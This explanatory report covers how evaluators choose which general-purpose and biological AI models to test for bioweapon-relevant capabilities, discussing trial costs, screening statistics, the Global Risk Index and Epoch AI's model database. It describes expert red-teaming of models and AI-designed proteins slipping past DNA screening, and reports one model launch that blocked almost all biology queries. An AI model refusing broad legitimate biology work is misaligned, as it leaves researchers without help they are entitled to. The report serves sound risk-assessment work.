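# Choosing which AI models to assess in detail, and keeping the assessments current

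## Why only some AI models can be assessed in detail

Many AI models are dual use, meaning that they have legitimate uses but could also be misused to cause serious harm. For example, a model that helps a vaccine researcher redesign a viral protein might also help someone trying to make a virus more dangerous. AI developers, government institutes and independent groups therefore test models for dangerous capabilities. A thorough test can take specialists weeks or months, and new models appear much faster than that, so evaluators have to choose which ones to assess in detail.

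The choice is hardest in biology, where two sorts of model matter. A general-purpose model, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, handles many kinds of task and takes instructions in ordinary language. A biological AI tool is trained mainly on biological data such as protein or DNA sequences. Smith, Rose and colleagues, in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, call such tools narrow but highly capable. Examples include tools that design proteins, assemble genomes or simulate experiments. A handful of companies build the leading general-purpose models, whereas the leading biological AI tools come from laboratories across academia and industry. Epoch AI's database of biological models lists far more of these tools than anyone has tested in depth, though most may not need such testing. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry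 body Frontier Model Forum, concentrates on tools that help to design, engineer or optimise something biological, and sets aside many tools for classification and quality control.

### Kinds of assessment and what they cost

The assessment method that takes the fewest resources is to read the paper in which a tool's makers describe it, ask some experts, and judge what the tool could add to an attempt to build a weapon. Smith, Rose and colleagues argue for starting with this method in *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, because it takes so few resources that nobody has to pick a small subset of tools beforehand. The Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools largely uses this method. The method's weakness is that the paper will not include a capability nobody looked for.

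A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that evaluators give to different models, usually with automatic scoring. Running one can cost anywhere from less than a dollar to thousands of dollars. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists prices from AI testing in general. One run of ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific tasks, costs between 19 cents and $77, depending on the model and its set-up. One run of PaperBench, in which the model tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, costs about $9,500. Single runs also give noisy results, and repeating them is expensive. Testing nine models once on nine benchmarks cost about $40,000, so running every test eight times would cost roughly $320,000.

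Writing a good benchmark costs more than running it. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical laboratory questions, cost $0.4 million to write, and reports $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a broader set of biology questions. The builders pay this once and can reuse the benchmark on every new model until many models score near the top and it can no longer distinguish between them. This is commonly called saturation (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

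A biology benchmark can lose much of its use well before that point. Expert virologists average 22.1% on Virology Capabilities Test questions in their own specialties, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in a system card (a safety report on a single model) in April 2026, scored 57.4%. Evaluators used such tests mainly to argue that a model knew less than an expert and was therefore unlikely to be dangerous, but they can no longer make that argument.

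In expert red-teaming, specialists work with a model and try to get harmful help from it, changing their approach as they go. Anthropic had more than a dozen experts do this with Mythos Preview. They rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). The median biology rating was 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time. With panels of this size, the results depend a lot on individual judgement. When Anthropic tested a successor, Claude Mythos 5.1, later in 2026, two of its chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, while a third expert rated it 0.

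An uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without help from an AI model. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA, and gave them 16 hours over three days. Six worked with the internet alone, ten with an older model and twelve with Mythos Preview. Protocols from the Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 critical failures out of a possible 18, compared with 6.6 for the older model. Although the trial was fairly small and involved no laboratory work, it took too long for the release schedule. Anthropic ran its red-teaming and uplift trials on an earlier snapshot of the model and relied on automated tests to show that the snapshot was comparable to the released version.

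The largest public trial in a real laboratory cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, METR reports, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, to teach themselves the steps for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use the best general-purpose models of the time, with safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI help completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

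Even so, the trial's estimate is imprecise. So few people in either group finished that the 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the control group's rate to 2.6 times it. Hong and colleagues did see signs that AI helped. People with AI got further through the intermediate steps, and they succeeded at the cell culture task about six days sooner. The trial makes a very large effect on novices in mid-2025 look unlikely, but it can't exclude a doubling of their success rate.

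Biological AI tools are also hard to assess because their output is often a molecule, which somebody has to make to find out whether it works. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) tested redesigned versions of harmless proteins in place of toxins, and concluded that such testing takes significant time, skill and resources. Other tests are too dangerous to run at all. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* gives the example of using a tool to design a novel virus and then measuring its virulence, which would also be too costly. Different tools also need different tests. Smith and colleagues point out that a test of whether a protein design tool can produce new toxins is useless for a tool that assembles genomes.

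### What a result can establish

NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing, have convened a working group of evaluators from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. NTI's August 2026 overview, *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, says of the whole range of tests that "[n]one of these evaluations directly measure biological risk."

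The tests measure different things. Benchmarks and most red-teaming estimate a capability, meaning how well a particular system performs particular tasks. A low score helps to rule out a capability only if the test could have detected it and the testers got the system to perform as well as it can. Other tests check safeguards, such as a filter that blocks dangerous questions, and a good result on these is not evidence that the underlying model lacks the dangerous knowledge. An uplift trial estimates a change in human performance for the people, tasks and resources in that trial. Before inferring risk from any of these results, NTI asks for a threat model, which describes who would attack, in what setting and by what route, and for evidence that the capability removes an obstacle on that route or makes the harm worse. For example, a model that answers virology questions gives little help to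 someone who can't obtain the materials.

GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* shows how much that last step requires. It combines historical cases, expert estimates and forecasts. If AI increased the share of science graduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack, the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That increase is equivalent to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion. An uplift trial could supply the 10-point figure, but nearly everything else in the calculation comes from other sources.

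Simpler assessments can also mislead. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), non-experts planned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks with and without an AI model, and specialists graded the plans. By one measure, the model's instructions reached expert level in all four domains. But when the team tested whether people planned better with the model than with public tools alone, they could confirm a material difference only in the radiological domain.

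### Choosing a model now, and choosing it again

An evaluator has to compare many models at one moment to choose which to assess now, but deciding when to reassess a model requires comparing its present circumstances with those of its last test. The two decisions require different information, and an evaluator can be good at one and neglect the other.

A model may need to be reassessed even if it hasn't changed. NTI notes that measured performance depends on the system around the model and on the test procedure, so a higher reasoning-effort setting may change a score without a new release. For biological AI tools, which used to require considerable technical skill, the larger change is in who can use them. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, agents built on general-purpose models can increasingly do some biological design work by themselves. *Agentic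 BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) is a benchmark of how well such models operate protein design tools, and its results suggest that they can find the relevant information, identify a suitable tool and run it. A 2023 risk rating that assumed few people could operate a tool may therefore be out of date, even if the tool's code is the same.

Because the tests are expensive, there are long gaps between assessments. METR proposes laboratory trials about twice a year, each covering several models, with benchmarks run on every model between trials. The proposal assumes that a developer can still tighten safeguards after a bad result. This isn't true for a model with open weights, which are parameters that anyone can download and nobody can in practice recall. For those models, the assessment before release matters much more than any later one.

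### Triage as a screening test

Triage means using information that is quick to gather to decide which models get a detailed assessment, and in what order. This information may come from reading, a quick benchmark, or a proxy, which is an easily observed feature, such as training compute or citations, that stands in for a direct measure of dangerous capability. Triage works like medical screening, where a quick test on many people determines who gets a slower one, and the same arithmetic applies to both.

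In a hypothetical example, 20 of 1,000 biological AI tools are dangerous. A screen catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of dangerous tools that the screen flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of harmless tools that it does not flag, 882 of 980, or 90%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged tools that are dangerous, 16 of 114, or 14%. Despite the high sensitivity and specificity, six out of seven alarms are false because dangerous tools are rare. If 200 of the 1,000 tools were dangerous, the same screen would flag 160 of them and 80 harmless ones, and its positive predictive value would be 67%.

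A screen with a 14% hit rate is still useful. If the evaluators can do 30 detailed assessments, and each gives the right answer, assessing 30 tools picked at random from those flagged would find about 4 dangerous ones on average (30 × 16/114 = 4.2). Picking 30 from all 1,000 would find 0.6. The screen therefore lets the evaluators find seven times as many dangerous tools with the same number of assessments, although about 12 dangerous tools would be flagged but not assessed, and the screen would wrongly clear 4 more.

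When evaluators can assess only 30 tools, reducing false alarms helps more than reducing misses. Raising sensitivity to 100% would put all 20 dangerous tools among 118 flagged ones, and 30 assessments would find about 5 of them. Halving the false alarms while keeping sensitivity at 80% would leave 65 flagged tools, and 30 assessments would find about 7 dangerous ones. Missed tools are also very hard to detect. An evaluator who spent all 30 assessments on unflagged tools to check the screen would expect to find 0.14 dangerous ones, and would most likely find none. Real evaluators don't know that there are 20 dangerous tools, so they can't read their screen's sensitivity from a table like this one.

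Screening in stages gets round part of the problem. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, suggest starting with cheap tests and moving to costlier ones only when the results are unclear or worrying. Their example comes from cybersecurity. A test called HonestCyberEval shows the model the very stretch of code in which the testers have planted a flaw. A model that fails with so much help is unlikely to manage a real attack, while success is only a weak sign of danger, because real attackers get no such pointer. In screening terms, the cheap test should have high sensitivity, and a low specificity is tolerable because a harder test follows. (Mougan and colleagues themselves use "sensitive" for a test that detects changes in performance and "specific" for one that bears on the risk in question.)

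### When an assessment is worth its cost

Screening ranks models by how likely they are to be dangerous, and that is only part of what an evaluator needs to know. Decision theorists judge a piece of information by the better decisions it leads to. A simple version of the rule for a model is to assess it when

p × d × V > cost

where p is the chance that the model is dangerous, d the chance that finding this out changes somebody's decision, and V the harm avoided if it does. The three multiply because the assessment prevents harm only if the model is dangerous and someone then acts on the finding. If any one of them is close to zero, so is the benefit.

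Two more invented cases show why the riskiest model is not always the one most worth assessing. In both, V is $100 million and a detailed assessment costs $1.9 million, the price of the laboratory trial. Tool A is probably dangerous (p = 0.6), but thousands of people have already downloaded its weights, so there is little left to decide (d = 0.02). The expected benefit of assessing it is $1.2 million, less than the cost. Tool B is much less likely to be dangerous (p = 0.1), but its makers have not released it yet and would hold it back if the result were bad (d = 0.5). The expected benefit is $5 million, so the money should go to tool B.

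Developers already reason like this. Anthropic says that it may omit uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment. In other words, it judges that p × d is small for these models. For Mythos 5.1, p is high but d is low. Anthropic treats the model as able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, although it can't say with full confidence whether the model has that ability. The safeguards for a model that does are already in place, so a trial to settle the question would change little.

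The rule counts only the harm that a bad result prevents, but a good result has value too. Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries when it launched its Fable 5 model, out of concern about dual use, and evidence that some of those queries were safe to answer would have been useful to every biologist affected. The rule's inputs are also guesses, and V is the most uncertain. If V were the full $100 billion a year in GovAI's scenario, a $1.9 million assessment would pay for itself with p × d as low as one in 50,000, and nearly every model would qualify. No single finding would avert all of that harm, but many models would still qualify if V were only a small fraction of it.

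In practice, a shortage of skilled people often limits assessments more than money does. METR names this shortage, especially of people who can run a trial's operations, as the main barrier to doing more trials. An evaluator with one such team and a long list of qualifying models does better to rank the models by p × d × V per month of the team's time than to check separately whether each one meets the threshold.

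## The Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools

In September 2025, two policy research groups, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, published the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools. Webster, Moulange and colleagues listed every biological AI tool they could find, picked out 57 of the most advanced, and rated each one from documents without running it. Zakaria (2026), a co-author of the index, writes in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that one of its uses is to help choose key tools for deeper assessment.

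### From 1,131 tools to 57

The team first defined eight categories of tool:

- viral vector design
- protein engineering
- small biomolecule design
- genetic modification and genome design
- pathogen property prediction
- immune system modelling and vaccine design
- host–pathogen interaction prediction
- experimental design, simulation and automation

All eight have ordinary uses in medicine. Many gene therapies, for instance, use viral vectors, which are viruses that researchers have altered to carry genes into cells. The categories matter for the scoring because a worrying capability in one kind of tool may not apply to another. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) describes the index's list of such capabilities as detailed and arranged by category. *Biosecurity Statements Repository* adapts the categories for its own classification of tools.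 But Zakaria warns that the boundaries between kinds of tool are blurring, and that a rigid scheme misses risks that arise when capabilities combine.

The team then found 890 tools through a literature search, 196 through expert suggestions and 45 through a targeted search, for a total of 1,131 unique tools from 76 countries. Because the three figures add up to the number of unique tools, the last two probably count only tools that the literature search missed, which would be 241, or about a fifth of the total.

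Nobody knows how many tools all three searches missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by making two separate catches and measuring their overlap, and the same method could be applied here. Suppose the experts had named 400 tools, of which 204 were already on the literature list. The literature search would then have found 51% of the experts' tools. If it found the same share of all tools, its 890 tools would imply that about 1,745 exist. A real estimate would require the actual overlap, which a count of unique tools leaves out. Even then, the estimate would probably be too low, because experts tend to name the well-known tools that a literature search also finds.

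The team then made two cuts, which removed 95% of the tools before scoring began. The first kept 367 tools with potential frontier capabilities, meaning they might be among the most advanced of their kind. The second kept 57 finalists, chosen to balance the tasks within each category, the types and architectures of tool, and the capabilities relevant to misuse.

The first round of selection uses technical advancement as an imperfect proxy for danger. An older tool adds little risk if a better one is freely available. But if the better tool is private, an attacker might well use the older one, which a filter for frontier capabilities could remove from the list.

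The second cut chooses tools for variety, which is a good way to survey what a field can do but a poor way to find all of its most dangerous tools. If one category held ten similar tools that all deserved the highest rating, the team would score only two or three of them. The rest would have no rating, which readers could easily mistake for a low-risk rating.

### How a tool gets its rating

The team recorded general facts for its survey of the field, such as when tools came out and where their developers work. It also mapped tools onto a "risk chain", the series of steps that leads to harm. The rating itself is based on two scores.

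The first score is for misuse-relevant capability. According to Hanke and colleagues, it runs from "very low" to "critical" and depends partly on which properties of a pathogen the tool could help to alter. The second is for maturity and availability, or roughly how finished a tool is and how easily an outsider can get it. The team combines the two into a composite score of "recommended action" (Red), "consider action" (Amber) or "no immediate action required".

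Using both scores makes sense because a powerful tool is not an urgent concern if nobody can obtain it, and neither is a popular tool that can do no harm. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) sorts biological AI into tiers in much the same way, but counts the severity of possible consequences as a separate factor.

To illustrate the combination with an invented example, suppose a university group builds a model that predicts how a livestock virus will evolve, so that vaccine makers can prepare for new variants. The model belongs under pathogen property prediction. An assessor reads the group's paper and scores the capability as high, because the model deals with a property that matters in an outbreak. The score is below critical because the group has shown results for only one animal virus. The grid below has the index's two dimensions and three outcomes, but its levels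 and cut-offs are invented for illustration.

| Capability | Private or barely working | Rough code or restricted access | Polished and open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No action | No action | No action |
| Medium | No action | No action | Amber |
| High | No action | Amber | Red |
| Critical | Amber | Red | Red |

The same model, making the same predictions, can be rated differently depending on how the group releases it. It needs no immediate action if the group keeps it private, is rated Amber if the group posts rough code that a specialist could get working, and is rated Red if the group releases a polished package with open weights.

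The outcome also depends on who does the scoring. A second assessor might think a livestock virus poses little danger to people and score the capability as medium, which would move the polished version from Red to Amber. Five of the nine possible one-step changes in capability in this grid change the outcome. Hanke and colleagues point out that even experts apply the terms of dual-use reviews differently. They recommend standard criteria anchored by examples, and at least two independent reviewers for each case.

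A single colour can also cover cases that need different responses. In the grid, a critical tool with restricted access and a high-capability tool with open weights are both Red. Developers can still tighten access to the first, but not to the second, because its weights are already public. Anyone acting on a rating would want to see the two scores behind it.

### The results and the recommended follow-up

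According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, the team rated 13 of the finalists Red and 15 Amber. The other 29 need no immediate action.

| Rating | Tools | Share of finalists | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 13 | 23% | Action recommended, with in-depth testing of priority tools as a matter of urgency |
| Amber | 15 | 26% | Follow-up assessment, decided case by case |
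| No immediate action | 29 | 51% | None for now |

Several of the Red tools have functions such as predicting mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that protein engineering is the category with the most tools in need of action. That ranking is hard to interpret without knowing how many finalists came from each category, because a category with more finalists has more chances to produce a Red tool.

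Zakaria recommends evaluations and red-teaming for the priority tools. The Red tools are about 1% of the 1,131, and Red and Amber together come to 28, so a few specialist teams could plausibly assess them all. The other recommendations include technical safeguards, better oversight, international coordination and periodic reassessment.

Zakaria also wants future assessments to include threat modelling and cost–benefit analysis. Cost–benefit analysis would fill a gap, because neither of the index's two scores measures benefit. A tool that predicts how a virus will escape immunity may be rated Red and still be one of a vaccine maker's most useful tools. But adding a benefit score would be difficult, because Hanke and colleagues find that clear criteria for benefits are underdeveloped across the life sciences and don't yet exist for biological AI tools. Until they do, a Red rating is a good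 reason to examine a tool closely but not a strong reason to withdraw it.

The ratings also go out of date quickly. Most of the finalists had come out in the 18 months before the research. By December 2026 the index was 15 months old, so it may predate many of the tools now at the frontier. RAND describes existing assessments as "mostly static and descriptive" and is building a successor, the Risk Index Observatory, to keep the ratings current.

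### What 13 out of 57 means

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the share of Red tools as 23% of "the highest-performing tools", which is easy to misread because the team chose the finalists partly for variety. They are not a random sample of high-performing tools, let alone of all tools. The index establishes only that at least 13 tools were Red. There would be 84 if the same share held among the 367 shortlisted tools, and 258 if it held among all 1,131.

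The true number is probably well below 258, because less advanced tools should generally have less worrying capabilities and the team deliberately included a range of capabilities relevant to misuse. Hanke and colleagues cite the index to claim that most biological AI tools pose no substantial risk. This is plausible, since just over half of the finalists needed no immediate action and the rest of the field is probably less risky. But the claim is partly an inference, because the other 1,074 tools were never scored.

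Nobody has published an estimate of how many dangerous tools the shortlisting missed. Making one would take less work here than for most screens, because the ratings come from reading. The team could rate a random sample of the 764 tools that fell at the first cut in the same way. If it rated 50 and found no Red tools, it could be 95% confident that the whole group contained no more than about 45. That would be only mildly reassuring, since 45 is more than three times the number the index found. Rating 200 and finding none would lower the limit to about 10, but it would take three and a half times as much scoring as the original index.

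Such a check would show only whether the shortlisting agreed with the team's own scoring. If the scoring misjudges a kind of tool, it will also misjudge the tools of that kind in the sample.

### Scoring from documents

Many biological AI tools are built for one job, which their developers describe in the paper, so documents are a reasonable guide to what these tools can do. They are a much weaker guide to foundation models, which learn from broad biological data and have many possible uses. Hanke and colleagues note that worrying capabilities are less apparent in these models than in narrow ones.

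Documents can make a tool look more dangerous than it is. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen for hazardous sequences, and Microsoft researchers found that AI-generated versions of harmful proteins could get past it. An assessor who read only that result might give protein design tools a very high score. But Hanke and colleagues report that the redesigned proteins were not active enough in laboratory tests. Although the weakness in the screening was real, the proteins were less dangerous than the computer results suggested.

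Documents can also make a tool look safer than it is. A paper describes a model as its makers released it, but if the weights are open, anyone can train it further. Further training on viral data can improve the model's performance at tasks relevant to misuse, even if its makers deliberately excluded such data, so an attacker may be using a more capable model than the one the paper describes.

The maturity score has a related weakness. A tool with poor documentation and awkward code looks immature to a human reader, but if an AI agent can run it anyway, the score is too low. Zakaria says the risk changes fundamentally when such tools connect to general-purpose AI that can plan, or become part of systems that automate repeated design. Measuring this requires hands-on tests. For a separate RAND report, for example, researchers gave language-model agents simple tasks with two biological AI tools.

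Document-based scoring is still a reasonable first step, because one team could apply it to tools as different as vaccine models and laboratory automation. But it scores some tools too high and others too low, and a rating of no immediate action required does not mean that a tool has passed a safety test.

### Open tools

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 8 of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) are fully open source.

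The scoring partly explains this, because availability raises a tool's rating. The Red group would contain more than its share of open tools even if openness had nothing to do with capability. Suppose 20 tools have high capability and 10 of them are open. If the rules make the open ones Red and the private ones Amber, every Red tool is open, although only half of the capable tools are. To find out whether more dangerous tools are also more open, the team would have to compare openness among tools with the same capability score.

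The availability score is a sensible measure of present danger, because people can use and modify an open tool without anyone noticing. The score is less helpful for deciding where to spend a limited testing budget, because making a tool open raises its rating towards Red but also removes many of the decisions that an assessment could inform. Testing may achieve more with a capable tool that is still private, which a grid like the one above would rate Amber or lower.

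Testing an open tool can still change what other people do, as the DNA screening case shows. Once researchers had found the weakness, the screening software could be patched without recalling any design tool. The same approach could work for other open tools if the harm depends on something that defenders control. But Manlangit and colleagues point out that US screening frameworks apply only when somebody orders synthetic DNA, so they don't cover designs that people share and refine without placing an order.

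Findings about an open tool can also affect its successors. If testing shows that one version has a dangerous capability, the developers can restrict access to the next version or leave certain viral data out of its training. Hanke and colleagues report that such filtering has reduced several models' performance on misuse-related tasks while preserving their general function. However, developers must filter the data before training, and others may be able to undo the effect if the weights are open.

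The index's first key recommendation goes further in this direction by asking developers and funders to apply the scoring rubrics before they fund or build a tool, when any part of it can still be changed. Hanke and colleagues also want reviews at this stage, and argue that they are feasible because so many biological tools have a known purpose from the start. But the index's team wrote the rubrics for finished tools. A planned tool has no maturity to score, and reviewers can judge its availability only from what its developers intend. Nobody has yet explored how well the rubrics work on plans.

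For an open tool with a Red rating, the most useful tests are those whose results somebody can act on, such as whether screening software catches the tool's outputs. The private tools that would be worth testing more broadly are the hardest to identify from documents. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) notes that some companies give outsiders no access to their latest models, which may prevent some misuse but also makes it harder to see what the models can do. If a company publishes little about such a model, a document-based index may underrate it or miss it.

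### Unnamed finalists

The team did not publish the names of the 57 finalists. Manlangit and colleagues interpret this as a deliberate choice to avoid spreading hazardous information, and they do the same in their own work. An attacker could learn from a list of the 13 Red tools which tools experts consider most useful for harm and which of those are ready to download. Publishing only the other 44 names would not solve the problem, because a reader who knows the field could guess many of the 13 that were left out.

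Keeping the names secret probably offers less protection for the best-known tools, because their makers have described them in papers and a skilled attacker could find them without help. A published list would mostly help people who know too little to search for themselves. Until recently, such people could have done little with the tools, but AI agents are making the tools easier for them to use, so the case for withholding the names may be getting stronger.

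The drawback is that outsiders can't check the ratings. Other experts can't score the same tools and compare results, and nobody outside can check in two years whether the Red tools were the ones that caused concern. Developers can't tell from the published results whether a particular tool is on the list, so they can't correct a mistake about it.

A second team could partly check the ratings without publishing names, by scoring the finalists in confidence and reporting only how often the two teams agreed. Two assessors who assigned ratings at random, in the proportions that the index found, would still agree on 38% of tools, so the agreement rate should be compared with that figure. Agreement on 45 of the 57 (79%) would be good evidence that the rubrics give consistent results when other people use them. For reviews of planned tools, Hanke and colleagues similarly propose an anonymised registry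 of decisions, which would show how consistently reviewers judge.

Manlangit and colleagues ran into the problem at a research hackathon in April 2026, when they set out to see which US and UK laws and policies cover the protein engineering tools that the index had flagged. Without the tools' names, they had to build a substitute list from Epoch AI's datasets. They started with 361 protein engineering models and linked 103 to a country, including 42 to the United States and 11 to the United Kingdom. They acknowledge that the list is only a proxy for the finalists, and that it omits some influential protein tools because Epoch AI's data either classed them as general-purpose or did not include them.

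## Epoch AI's database of biological models

The substitute list that Manlangit and colleagues used came from a much larger database of 1,196 AI models for biology, which Epoch AI published in February 2026. The funder Sentinel Bio commissioned the database, which covers models released from about September 2024 onwards and sorts them into nine categories adapted from the Global Risk Index. Most of the models are biological AI tools, but the database also includes frontier language models, which are the most advanced general-purpose models, and research agents, which plan or carry out research tasks.

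Each record in the database gives facts such as a model's developer, training data and openness, and whether the developer reports any safety testing or safeguards. The database doesn't rate risk, but an evaluator could use these facts to choose which models to assess in detail. How the team collected the facts and what it missed could affect that choice.

### From 34,000 papers to 1,196 models

The team searched Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large indexes of academic papers, and ChemRxiv, a server for chemistry preprints, and found roughly 34,000 candidate papers. A language model, GPT-5-mini, then classified each paper as "Yes", "No" or "Maybe" based on whether its title and abstract described the training of a relevant AI model. Papers marked "Yes" or "Maybe" went through a second filter that used the full text.

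Keeping the "Maybe" papers meant more screening, but the team judged that missing a relevant paper would be worse than screening an irrelevant one. As an invented example, suppose 2,000 papers got a "Maybe", 5% of them described a relevant model, and screening each full text cost 5 cents. The team would spend $100 to find 100 relevant papers, or $1 each. An evaluator choosing models for laboratory trials can't be nearly so lenient, because each model chosen by mistake may take up months of a specialist team's time.

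The rule helps only where the language model's answer was uncertain. A confident but wrong "No" removed a paper permanently, and only a check of rejected papers would show how often that happened. The team also dropped 165 papers that it would have had to buy individually.

The search may miss some of the same tools as the Global Risk Index, because collaborators at the two groups behind the index supplied the first version of the search's keywords. If those keywords don't cover a kind of tool, both lists may lack it. Comparing the two lists would then make each look more complete than it is.

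Another language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, extracted the details of each AI model from the remaining papers. Its instructions required word-for-word quotations to support what it recorded, which makes mistakes easier to find. People reviewed only 72 of the records in full. The other 1,124 rely on AI annotation, except that somebody checked every entry that reported safeguards. That check removes safeguards that Gemini wrongly reported, but can't find any that it overlooked.

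### The "notable" rule

To decide which 72 models would get a full manual review, the team used a triage rule of its own. A model counted as "notable" if it met any one of these criteria:

- a group or person noteworthy in biology, AI or a related field created it
- its code repository on GitHub had more than 1,000 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow
- its paper had more than 100 citations
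- its paper appeared in *Nature* or *Science*
- the team considered it notable for some other reason

The first criterion can be applied broadly or narrowly. The instructions for automated extraction were to flag any paper with an author at Harvard, Stanford, MIT or certain other institutions, and to count about 15 journals as prominent, including *PNAS* and *eLife*. Only 6% of the models ended up as notable, so the team presumably treated these flags as suggestions.

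The rule makes sense for a catalogue. A reviewer reads the paper and corrects the record, and an error about a famous model will mislead more readers than an error about an obscure one. Epoch AI doesn't present notability as a measure of danger. But stars and citations are easy to count, so an evaluator short of time might use the same rule to choose models for a detailed assessment, which would work only if more famous models tend to be more dangerous.

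A popular tool usually has working code and many users who can answer questions, so a malicious user could also find it and get it running. Fame is therefore a reasonable proxy for what the Global Risk Index calls maturity and availability, but a much poorer one for the index's other score, misuse-relevant capability. General-purpose models dominate the notable group, yet NTI reports that purpose-built tools still outperform large biological foundation models on specific tasks, and that the foundation models still struggle to predict the effects of viral mutations. A small laboratory's tool for predicting how one virus escapes immunity could be more useful to an attacker than a famous protein model, and might meet none of the first four criteria.

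Citations also take time to accumulate. The team counted them on 2 February 2026, when a paper from the previous month had almost no chance of having reached 100. The citation rule is therefore most likely to miss new models, even though assessing them has the best chance of changing a decision.

The team did give weight to danger elsewhere in the process. In its extraction instructions, it told the language model to treat tools that predict the properties of pathogens as a high priority and not to miss any. A notability rule for safety purposes could give these tools similar priority by sending every one, however obscure, to a human reviewer.

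### How many developers report tests or safeguards

The database distinguishes three kinds of precaution. A risk assessment is a formal process before release, such as threat modelling or consulting biosecurity experts. A risk-related evaluation tests whether the model can perform a dangerous task. Safeguards are measures to reduce harm, such as blocking dangerous outputs or removing dangerous sequences from the training data. Epoch AI published the results as percentages, and the counts below are calculated from them.

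| | All models | Frontier language models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented risk assessment | 30 (2.5%) | 18 | 12 |
| Risk-related evaluation | 28 (2.3%) | 19 | 9 |
| Safeguards | 38 (3.2%) | 21 | 17 |
| Total in database | 1,196 | 22 | 1,174 |

Of the 22 frontier language models, 19 report an evaluation. Only nine of the other 1,174 models do, which is less than 1%. The few developers of these other models that report one include the Arc Institute, which built the genome model Evo 2, and Google, whose AI Co-Scientist is a research assistant and not a biological AI tool in the usual sense. Fewer than nine biological AI tools may therefore have a reported evaluation.

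These figures don't mean that 97% of developers have been careless. A tool that predicts whether a drug will dissolve has little need of a biosecurity evaluation, and the database includes hundreds of tools for designing small molecules. It would be more useful to know what share of the dangerous tools has been tested, but nobody can calculate that without first working out which tools are dangerous. The figures may also somewhat understate how many developers took precautions, because the language model looked for them in each model's paper, and a developer might describe them elsewhere. Its instructions were also strict, and a sentence saying that the benefits of release outweigh the risks did not count as an assessment.

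The same percentages allow a rough check of whether better-known models are more dangerous. About 35% of the 72 notable models, or 25, have safeguards. If all 22 frontier language models are notable, as seems almost certain, then 21 of those 25 are frontier language models and only four are not. Of the 17 models with safeguards that are not frontier language models, the other 13 are therefore not notable.

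If developers mostly add safeguards to tools that worry them, the notable rule missed about three-quarters of the worrying tools. It still did better than chance, since four of the 50 other notable models have safeguards (8%), compared with 13 of the 1,124 models that are not notable (1.2%). But safeguards are a crude sign of danger. A prominent laboratory may add them because it has more staff or attracts more scrutiny, which would make fame look like a better guide to danger than it is.

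Copying the notable rule would also waste effort, because nearly a third of the places would go to frontier language models, and their developers already test most of them. Removing those models from the queue first would free 22 places for biological AI tools.

An evaluator might also give models with safeguards lower priority, but the type of safeguard matters. Of the 21 frontier language models with safeguards, 20 filter requests or outputs while the model is running. Only one of the 17 other models with safeguards does so. Eleven use safety techniques applied after the main training, and six, including Evo 2 and the open version of the protein model ESM3, were trained without dangerous sequences. Filtering at run time works well only while the developer controls the computer that runs the model, and many of these developers release their code or weights. About 58% of the models in the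 database have public code for running them and 23% have open weights, while 3.8% are available only through an interface that the developer controls. Epoch AI warns that the presence of a safeguard is not evidence that a model can't cause harm.

The public version of the database leaves out the information on safeguards, although researchers with a legitimate interest can ask for it. This is less secretive than the Global Risk Index, which withholds the names of tools. Outsiders can check most of the catalogue but can't use it to find which models lack safeguards.

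### Models built on other models

Developers often fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. In the database, 253 of the 1,196 models (21%) were made this way. The most common starting point, used for 58 models, is ESM-2, a family of protein language models trained on millions of protein sequences. ProtBERT was used for 15, and AlphaFold2 and ProtGPT2 for seven each.

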